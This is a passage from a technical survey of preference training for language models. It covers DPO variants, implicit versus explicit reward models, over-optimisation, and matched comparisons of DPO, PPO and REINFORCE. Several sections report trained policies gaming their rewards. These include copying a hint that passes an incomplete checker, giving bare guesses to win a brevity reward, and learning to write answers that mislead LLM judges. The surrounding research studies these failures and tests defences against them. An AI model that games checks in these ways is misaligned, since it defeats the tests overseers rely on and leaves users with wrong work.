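But SimPO lacks the KL penalty and the derivation that connects DPO to reinforcement learning. Its β only scales the reward and doesn't hold the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the policy stayed close anyway, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the tendency of language models to retain what they have learned. These conditions may not hold in longer or more aggressive training, where the *Guide* warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO. Like DPO's loss, SimPO's depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards,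 so it can fall while both answers become less likely.

### Adding the chosen answer's likelihood

The most direct remedy for displacement is to add a penalty for making the chosen answer unlikely:

$$\ell=\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)$$

In the first email example, the DPO loss fell by 0.51 when A dropped from 0.20 to 0.10. The added term would rise by 0.69λ, so this displacement would still reduce the total loss unless λ were above about 0.74.

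Shi, Land and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron used a term of this kind, partly to preserve the desired format of answers. The drawback is that the policy also learns to imitate the chosen answers, including those that are merely better than a bad alternative. Experiments with Command R by Shi, Land and colleagues suggest that a very high likelihood for these answers can make a policy's output less varied and the policy less able to handle new prompts. In the refusal experiment, the added term prevented the fall in refusal rates, but filtering the data raised them further.

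Other variants interfere less with the policy. DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference policy, so the penalty doesn't keep pushing that answer up. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the downward push on the rejected answer once that answer is unlikely enough. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) adjusts the balance between the pushes on the chosen and rejected answers during training. Weakening the push on rejected answers makes displacement less likely, but the policy then learns less from examples of what to avoid.

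It may also be possible to keep the difficult pairs that cause displacement and train on them differently. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) used a curriculum, which orders training by difficulty. On UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this produced better policies than DPO-Positive or DPO with an added likelihood term.

### The implicit reward as a reward model

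A policy trained with DPO can also score answers, so we can compare it with an explicit reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The explicit model applied a linear layer to its representation of the whole answer, while the implicit one used the log-ratio. They used six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and repeated each run three times.

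After training on UltraFeedback, they tested the models on unseen pairs from the same dataset, on versions of those pairs that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and on mathematics and code. They also trained models on RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They tested these models on another mathematics test for the change of wording, and on chat and code for the change of domain. The table gives the share of pairs that each kind of model ordered correctly.

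| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics solutions | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

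The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit model when the wording changed, but not when the subject changed. It led by ten points on mathematics and code, so explicit models don't always generalise better. The near-tie in the last row is less informative because guessing would give 50 per cent.

In a simpler test of the effect of wording, Razin, Lin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer the answers that agreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. The explicit models also ranked paraphrases of them perfectly, but the implicit models were right only about 2 per cent of the time, which means they had learned to prefer the paraphrases that disagreed.

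### Why wording matters more to the implicit reward

Suppose both kinds of model learn to prefer Yes to No, and then must choose between Sure and Nope. An explicit model represents Yes as (1, 0), No as (−1, 0), Sure as (0.9, 0.3) and Nope as (−0.9, 0.3). Training moves the weights of its linear layer in the direction of Yes minus No, which is (2, 0). A step of 0.1 times this vector raises the score of Sure by 0.18 and lowers that of Nope by 0.18. The preference carries over because words with similar meanings have similar representations.

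The output layer of a language model has a separate list of weights for each token. If the rest of the network stays fixed, training on a pair in which Yes is preferred to No raises the score of Yes and lowers that of No, but leaves the scores of Sure and Nope unchanged, so the gap between the implicit rewards of Sure and Nope remains zero. Razin, Lin and colleagues prove that under these conditions, an implicit reward model has an accuracy of exactly 50 per cent on pairs of unseen one-token answers. An explicit reward model can order them correctly if its representations separate good answers from bad ones.

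With longer answers, the result can be worse than a failure to generalise. Token probabilities sum to one at each position, so making the wording of a chosen answer more likely can make a paraphrase with different tokens less likely. Making a rejected answer less likely can likewise make its paraphrases more likely. This explains how the implicit reward models could reverse the preferences in the simple test. The proofs assume fixed internal representations, but the predicted weakness also appeared in experiments that trained the whole network.

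### Whether generating is the obstacle

A rival explanation is that an implicit reward model has a harder task because the same network also has to generate answers. If recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, an explicit reward model should have an advantage because it only has to recognise good answers.

Razin, Lin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is thought to be very hard in general. They trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on descriptions of networks, with a valid route as the chosen answer and an invalid one as the rejected. On unseen networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0 per cent, but the implicit models did not generate any valid routes.

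A model trained with direct preference optimisation can give a correct answer a high implicit reward and still almost never generate it, because the implicit reward measures a relative change in probability. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer with probability $10^{-12}$. With β = 0.1, an implicit reward of 1 means that training has multiplied this probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises it to only about $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$.

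The test shows that a model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to generate them. This weakens the argument that implicit rewards order answers less accurately because the model must also learn to generate. Generation may still make learning harder on other tasks, such as judging ordinary text. Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why a separate reward model can lead to a better policy could also still hold, because it concerns the search for a good policy as well as the accuracy of the scores.

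The researchers also tested whether the implicit reward is less accurate because it depends on representations of unfinished answers or because it subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. To test the first explanation, they trained explicit models on the representations of every token. To test the second, they trained implicit models without a reference policy. Neither explanation accounted for the difference in accuracy.

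A more accurate implicit reward doesn't necessarily mean a better policy. In Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with the policy's win rate.

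## Over-optimisation with and without a separate reward model

When developers train a policy on a learned reward, its answers usually improve at first. If training continues for long enough, the learned reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation. This also happens with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

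A learned score is partly true quality and partly error, and training favours high scores whatever their source. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a simple case in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If both have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than average. Higher-scoring answers are therefore still better on average, but by half as much as their scores suggest.

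Quality falls only if the errors behave differently from this, for example if they grow as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, even when it no longer helps.

The email example shows the effect if we add answer D, a three-page apology with a true reward of −2. The reference policy gives D with probability 0.001, taken from C's probability. The reward model scores A, B and C correctly, but its training data contains only short apologies, and it gives D a score of 4. The table shows the policy that maximises the learned score minus the KL penalty.

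| β | KL divergence | Probability of D | Average learned score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 0.18 | 2.17 | 1.09 |
| 0.25 | 6.32 | 0.94 | 3.87 | −1.74 |

At first the penalty keeps D unlikely because D is so rare under the reference policy. But the penalty depends only on how far the probabilities move, not on whether the higher score is accurate, so weakening it to get more of A eventually produces more of D too. The best of these settings is β = 1, but a developer who sees only the learned score can't tell, because that score keeps rising down the table.

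### The 2022 experiments with a gold model

Measuring this effect precisely would take very many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

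They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling takes $n$ answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

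The constants $a$ and $b$ have to be fitted for each method and can vary with the reward model. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, so a larger $b$ means an earlier peak. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.5 in both, the peaks would come at KL divergences of 1 and 7.4. The best-of-$n$ formula was chosen using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and held when checked up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near $d=0$, where its slope becomes infinite.

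Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$, so the policy could move further before quality fell. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters improved less than one with 1.2 billion, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise.

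Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It only made the policy converge sooner, much as early stopping would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model during training. If the policy covers the same total distance in $k$ equal rounds, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same, the final gold score rises by $b\,d\log k$. Fresh labels therefore help most where over-optimisation is worst. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, and they did not test it experimentally.

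A gold model also leaves out the errors of human labellers, who can prefer an answer that only looks right. Even a perfect model of their preferences would then reward that answer.

### When the KL penalty is enough

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the KL penalty's protection depends on how common extreme errors are. Suppose the share of the reference policy's answers with an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. One answer in a million then has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise copies the reference policy, raises its average score by about 10 or more, while its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.08.

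Giving an answer with an error above a million once in 100,000 times achieves the same gain with a divergence of 0.00015. The average score can therefore rise without limit with almost no divergence, while nearly every answer stays the same.

Weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if true quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores, which suggests light-tailed errors. But they doubt that errors are independent of true quality in practice. In the email example, they are not independent, because the only error is on the worst answer.

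### How much more labels help

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the reference policy can't exceed

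$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of $N$ normal draws is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. A KL budget of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ answers, and $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ answers. Whichever number is smaller limits the gain.

The returns from labelling fall quickly. With $p=1$, the limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by only 37 per cent. The formula also suggests increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget wastes labels and a larger one risks over-optimisation. However, the formula gives only an upper limit, which levels off, and does not predict how far quality falls when the policy is over-optimised.

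Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0 per cent for $\log M$, 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1 per cent for $M$. Returns clearly diminish rapidly, but the exact formula is less certain. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, so they don't show whether the formula holds when reinforcement learning changes the policy.

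### Over-optimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model. In summarisation experiments with three sizes of Pythia model, they compared DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. SLiC stops widening the gap in implicit reward between a pair of responses once it reaches 1. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with the dataset's own.

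For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to worsen almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which has the same shape as the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted about equally well. The experiments therefore show that DPO's win rates rise and fall in a similar way, but not that they follow the reinforcement learning formula in particular.

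Training statistics didn't show when to stop training. With DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward were equally poor guides to the win rate. With IPO, accuracy was weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both, and the relationship disappeared among models of the same size. A developer therefore has to sample answers at several points in training and judge them, which gives up some of DPO's simplicity.

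### Wrong scores and missing scores

Over-optimisation has different causes with and without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores every new answer. Over-optimisation begins when the policy produces answers like D, whose scores are too high, and training makes such answers more likely.

If D isn't in the dataset, DPO never scores it, so the loss does nothing to keep D rare. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues show this with a small network that makes a series of three-way choices. They first trained it on the preferred sequence from a single labelled pair, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC. With each method, substantial probability moved to sequences that weren't in the data, while the labelled sequences became less likely, as in likelihood displacement.

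When a reward model gives a bad answer a high score, developers can see the mistake, label that answer and retrain the reward model. DPO has no separate reward score to check, and its loss may look normal even when the trained model gives bad answers. New answers and labels can help in both cases, but offline DPO doesn't collect them.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tries to correct DPO without new labels by using importance sampling, which reweights existing answers to resemble samples from a different policy. With weak regularisation, this kept the policy close to the reference policy and avoided over-optimisation, as measured by a gold reward model. Reweighting adds no information about the quality of answers missing from the data, so the benefit probably comes from keeping the policy near answers that are present.

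Both approaches can also learn a bias from the labels. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured how much of the variation in DPO's implicit reward was explained by answer length. Length explained more of it in smaller models and in models that had moved less from the reference policy. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't stop over-optimisation, so the policies exploited more than length.

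### Passing a check without doing the task

Policies can exploit a program that grades their answers if its test is incomplete, even though the grading involves no learned preferences. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) gave a small Qwen model six digits and a rule for replacing each with a pair of digits. A correct answer needed all twelve resulting digits, but the program checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits but an earlier mistake, so copying the hint passed the check.

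The researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the program would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty. The share of answers that passed rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. A correct answer and a copied hint earned the same reward.

This experiment made exploitation unusually easy, because the model had already learned to copy the hint. In a simpler simulation, the result depended on what share of the starting policy's accepted answers were wrong. At 10 per cent, training raised both acceptance and correctness. At 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout.

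Monitoring the rewards more closely can't solve the problem. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct, so it can't show whether any accepted answers are wrong, let alone which ones. They propose auditing some accepted answers for true correctness. The method estimates which change to the policy would make accepted errors more likely, removes the part that would also affect the overall pass rate, and moves the policy in the opposite direction.

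Correctness reached 97.2 per cent when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2 per cent when a random quarter were, with an average of 293 and 72 audits per run respectively. A simpler correction without the pass-rate adjustment improved more slowly at first but ended slightly higher in both cases. The extra labels therefore matter more than the adjustment. The audits in this experiment were always right, which would be harder to ensure for work that people have to judge.

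A learned judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts can have the same weakness. *SeekJudge* (2026) compares judges for agents that operate computer applications, using a rule-based test as the standard. Training an agent on an existing judge, CUAJudge, raised the agent's pass rate by 30.1 percentage points under that judge but by only 5.1 under the rules. Training on the SeekJudge model raised the two rates by 13.7 and 9.5 points, which is a smaller gap and a larger improvement under the rules.

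### When two sound rewards make a bad one

Over-optimisation can also occur when each reward measures what it should. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Reward | Problems solved in at least one of four attempts | Average length in tokens |
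|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

With either weighted sum, the model learned to output a bare guess. A short answer is easier to produce than a correct one, so brevity was the more reliable source of reward. Lowering its weight didn't help because GRPO normalises rewards within each group. If every answer in a group is wrong and only one is short, the short answer's advantage is the same whether brevity has a weight of 0.1 or 0.5. On hard problems, all the answers in a group are often wrong, so a small weight pushes the policy towards short guesses as strongly as a large one.

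In another test, the second reward was for giving a negative number as the final answer. A weight of 0.1 was low enough for the 4-billion-parameter model, but every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 failed for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

The last row of the table shows the defence that Li and colleagues propose. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a correct long answer earns 0.5 and a correct short one earns 1. The model solved somewhat fewer problems than when rewarded for correctness alone, but its answers were 44 per cent shorter. This defence requires one reward that should take priority and is hard to exploit. It would not have helped with the incomplete digit test.

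### Length and style under a ranking score

Policies can exploit a ranking reward model through any feature that tends to accompany preferred answers. Gao and colleagues mention policies that gave very long answers when short ones would have been better. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found a wider range of habits when they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on Bradley–Terry scores. They trained one version to reply to counselling patients and another to write short stories.

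By the end of training, about 60 per cent of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A reward model that scores answers one at a time can't detect this repetition, because neither word is a fault in a single answer. Some habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. The share of reasoning traces that named the internet forum that supplied the story prompts rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

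Baldo and colleagues' defence, Dynalize, looks for such habits during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and may describe one new behaviour that the reward model seems to favour wrongly. An LLM judge then checks every answer for the behaviours on the current list, and the answer loses 0.5 points for each one found. The system drops a behaviour from the list once it stops appearing. The table gives scores on separate benchmarks for counselling and creative writing.

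| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and reduced the later decline, but didn't eliminate it. The language model GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method. The method also had a clear advantage with a second judge, Kimi K3, with a final score of 4.06 against 3.54.

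The researchers also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs in which the chosen answer avoided the known habits and the rejected one showed at least one. Accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. A policy trained on the new model still over-optimised, mostly through different habits. Correcting known errors one batch at a time may therefore leave many others for a policy to exploit, and accuracy on a fixed test set does little to reveal them.

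### Swaying a judge

A pairwise judge rewards whatever makes an answer win, including confidence or flattery. Position bias is harder to exploit, since a policy doesn't normally control which answer comes first. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies with GRPO, using each answer's win rate against the rest of its group as the reward. When the judge gave verdicts without reasoning first, the policy exploited it severely. With a reasoning judge, the policy scored well with a stronger "gold-standard" judge and on Arena-Hard, but partly by learning to write answers that mislead LLM judges. A high win rate on a benchmark with an LLM judge may therefore be another symptom of over-optimisation.

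One possible defence is to give the judge an opposing argument. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge read only the solution, and its approval kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. In debate, a second copy of the model being trained criticised each solution before the judge decided, and earned more reward the less the judge approved of the solution.

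Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent in ordinary training and 74.7 per cent with debate, compared with 77.3 per cent when a program checked the answers. With debate, accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer. Some of that stability may come from slower training, because the debate run used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Slower training is less likely to explain the higher peak.

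The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a real mistake.

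## The methods compared on matched data

Most comparisons of these methods change the data as well as the method. The main exception is *HelpSteer2-Preference*, in which researchers at Nvidia collected ratings, graded preferences and written reasons for the same pairs of answers. They trained absolute, ranking and pairwise reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and compared DPO with reinforcement learning.

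### Three kinds of label for the same answers

Each labeller rated two answers to a prompt on the five HelpSteer2 attributes, then chose one of seven options. Six combined a preferred answer with a strength (slightly better, better or much better), and the seventh was for pairs in which neither answer was valid. There was no option for a tie. Labellers also explained their choice in their own words. Most pairs had three to five labellers.

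For each pair, the researchers kept the three preference labels that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10 per cent of pairs in which these three labels still differed by more than two points, then the 22 per cent whose rounded average was zero. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training. Agreement, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more, was 0.49 for the raw labels, 0.84 before the pairs averaging zero were dropped and 0.88 afterwards. As with the ratings, much of this rise comes from removing disagreement from the data.

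The preferences closely followed the difference between the two helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. Some of this consistency is expected, because the same people gave both kinds of label in one sitting. But 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still had an overall preference. The researchers take this as a sign that comparisons capture differences too small to show on a five-point scale.

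Part of that 45.5 per cent could come from the procedure. Labellers had instructions to prefer the shorter answer if two were otherwise tied. Keeping only the most similar labels can also produce agreement by chance. If labellers who see no difference pick one answer at random as slightly better, three of them will all agree a quarter of the time. With five labellers, at least three must agree, so the three most similar labels always show a preference.

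### Ratings and comparisons give similar accuracy

The table gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Absolute, five attributes | 92.4% |
| Absolute, helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss, starting from the helpfulness model | 93.7% |
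| Generative pairwise judge, best version | 90.0% |

The best absolute model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch differ by 0.3 points on RewardBench. The benchmark has 2,985 tasks, so sampling error alone is about half a point for a score of 93 per cent, even if every task counts equally. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose between learning rates and between saved versions of each model, which makes small differences even less reliable. They conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in them. The scaled loss, which gives strong preferences more weight, scored 1.2 points higher than the margin loss from scratch and 0.7 points higher when both started from the helpfulness model.

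Training the absolute model took two passes through HelpSteer2's ratings of about 20,000 answers and 24 node-hours on machines with eight GPUs each. Training the Bradley–Terry model took one pass through 6,766 pairs and 8 node-hours on the same kind of machine. Training on comparisons therefore produced similar accuracy from fewer examples.

The combined model scored 93.7, up from the helpfulness model's 93.0. When the researchers instead continued training the helpfulness model on pairs made from the original ratings, its score fell slightly, to 92.9. This is better evidence than the 45.5 per cent figure that the collected preferences contained something new, although the gain was less than a point. A model trained in the reverse order, on comparisons first and ratings second, scored only 92.2. The researchers suggest that when its training on ratings began, its outputs were so far outside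 the rating scale that the early errors were enormous.

They raised the combined model's score to 94.1 by extrapolation, moving its weights further in the direction the comparisons had already moved them. They tried almost 30 distances and kept the one that scored best on RewardBench, so some of the 0.4-point gain may be luck.

### A score of 3 and a score of −15

The absolute model's scores keep the meaning of the ratings, usually falling between 0 for an unhelpful answer and 4 for a perfectly helpful one. The extrapolated Bradley–Terry model's scores for RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. An answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the chosen answer as the rejected one, so a developer who treated zero as the boundary between good and bad would reject nearly everything.

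This model started from one that predicted ratings from 0 to 4. The Bradley–Terry loss does not keep scores in that range, and the extrapolation may have moved them further outside it.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* calls the absolute model well calibrated because its scores stay within the scale. Calibration usually means matching the average rating, which is a stronger property. The paper recommends absolute models for filtering training data by a threshold and Bradley–Terry models for reinforcement learning. The first recommendation rests on a real difference between the models, but the second rests mainly on the Bradley–Terry model's small lead in accuracy.

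### Reading one answer or two

The generative pairwise judge read both answers, wrote a comparison modelled on the labellers' reasons, and then named the better answer. It scored 88.1 per cent. A version trained to output only the number of the better answer did best, with 90.0, so training the judge to write reasons made its verdicts less accurate. Both beat the original Llama model, which scored 84.0 as a judge without further training.

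The researchers suspect that comparing two answers is harder because the model has to assess both and then weigh them against each other. Other matched experiments favour the two-answer model. *CharacterFlywheel* compares one-answer and two-answer models trained on the same preferences, with three ways of combining three annotators' labels. The two-answer model was more accurate in all six tests, by 0.5 to 2.6 points. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the best two-answer score was 72.9 per cent and the best one-answer score was 71.0 per cent.

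Jian and colleagues trained PaTaRM to score single answers, then also tested the same weights by giving the model both answers at once with a different prompt. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.3 per cent with single answers to 87.0 per cent with both for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 87.2 to 89.7 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter one. Some of this gain could come from avoiding tied scores.

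The largest advantage for judging two inputs together comes from a different field, the generation of driving videos. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, trained a model to generate videos of rare situations, such as a car spinning or rolling over, and needed a reward for how realistic the vehicles looked. To get labelled pairs without human labellers, they generated each scene three times, giving the video model a guide image for every frame, every second frame or every fourth frame. Fewer guide images produced worse vehicles, so they knew which of two pictures was better. A model that judged two pictures together ordered 95 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 91 per cent for one that scored each picture separately.

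However, the one-input model was at a disadvantage because its last layer limited every score to the range from 0 to 1. The researchers put the difference between two scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. That difference could be at most 1, so the model could never give a preference a probability above σ(1) ≈ 0.73, even when the preference was obvious. A fairer baseline would let the scores take any value.

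Zhang, Fan and colleagues also trained the video model with each reward for 200 steps. They report that training with the two-input model's reward produced better vehicles, but they show this only with example images. The two rewards also differed in form. The two-input model's reward was a win rate among 16 videos that counted only confident wins, while the other was a raw score.

The language experiments suggest that showing a model two answers at once usually raises its accuracy by one to three points. The judge in *HelpSteer2-Preference* is the exception, perhaps because it was trained on a small dataset and had to generate its verdict as text.

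Generative models have improved since then. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), from the same Nvidia group, collected more than 40,000 graded preferences and trained both Bradley–Terry and generative reward models on them. The best generative models reached 84.2 per cent on RM-Bench and 75.1 on JudgeBench, compared with 82.4 and 73.7 for the best Bradley–Terry models. However, the two types had different starting models, because the generative approach failed with the ordinary Llama model used for Bradley–Terry and worked only with one already trained to reason. Scoring with a generative model also took more than 100 times as much computation, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues consider impractical for reinforcement learning.

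### DPO, PPO and REINFORCE from the same starting model

*HelpSteer2-Preference* next trained policies from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. DPO used the labelled pairs, with the ordinary, margin or scaled loss. PPO and REINFORCE used the same prompts but sampled new answers and scored them with the reward model that had reached 94.1 on RewardBench. REINFORCE sampled four answers to each prompt, and each answer's baseline was the average reward of the other three. GPT-4 models judged the answers on all three benchmarks, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length.

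| Policy | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% | 1,729 |
| DPO, ordinary loss | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% | 1,502 |
| DPO, margin loss | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% | 1,497 |
| DPO, scaled loss | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8% | 58.6% | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6% | 85.0% | 2,200 |

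All three versions of DPO scored higher than the starting model on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 but about 3 points lower on Arena-Hard. That drop is within the margin of error, which is nearly 3 points for each score. No version beat PPO or REINFORCE on any benchmark, though the scaled version tied with PPO on MT-Bench. The researchers conclude that online training with a reward model is important.

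### Whether online training explains the gap

PPO and REINFORCE are both online, and here they used the same reward model and prompts. On Arena-Hard, REINFORCE leads PPO by 26 points, while PPO leads the best version of DPO by only 6. Most of REINFORCE's advantage over DPO must therefore come from something other than being online, such as the choice of baseline or how well each algorithm was tuned, though the researchers searched a larger range of settings for PPO than for the other methods.

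The comparison also gave the online methods more information, because the reward model used by PPO and REINFORCE was trained on both the preferences and the ratings, while DPO was trained only on the preferences. In an additional experiment, the researchers trained DPO on pairs made from the original ratings, and PPO with an older reward model trained on those ratings. This partly separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the method.

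| Labels | DPO, Arena-Hard | PPO, Arena-Hard | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | PPO, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 47.7% | 49.3% | 32.6% | 38.2% |
| Preferences (PPO's reward model also used ratings) | 52.8% | 58.6% | 40.4% | 43.8% |

PPO is ahead in both rows, which supports the case for online training. But PPO with the older reward model did worse than DPO with the newer labels on both benchmarks, and on Arena-Hard it fell below the starting model. Better labels therefore helped more than new answers did. The first row isn't perfectly matched, because the older reward model was built on an earlier version of Llama.

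Length is another possible explanation. REINFORCE's answers were 27 per cent longer than the starting model's, and DPO's were 13 per cent shorter. In the two tables, every policy that wrote shorter answers than the starting model scored below it on Arena-Hard, and both policies that wrote longer answers scored above it. But length can't explain everything, because REINFORCE gained almost 20 points on AlpacaEval 2 after the correction for length, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 79.2 on Arena-Hard with shorter answers than the starting model's.

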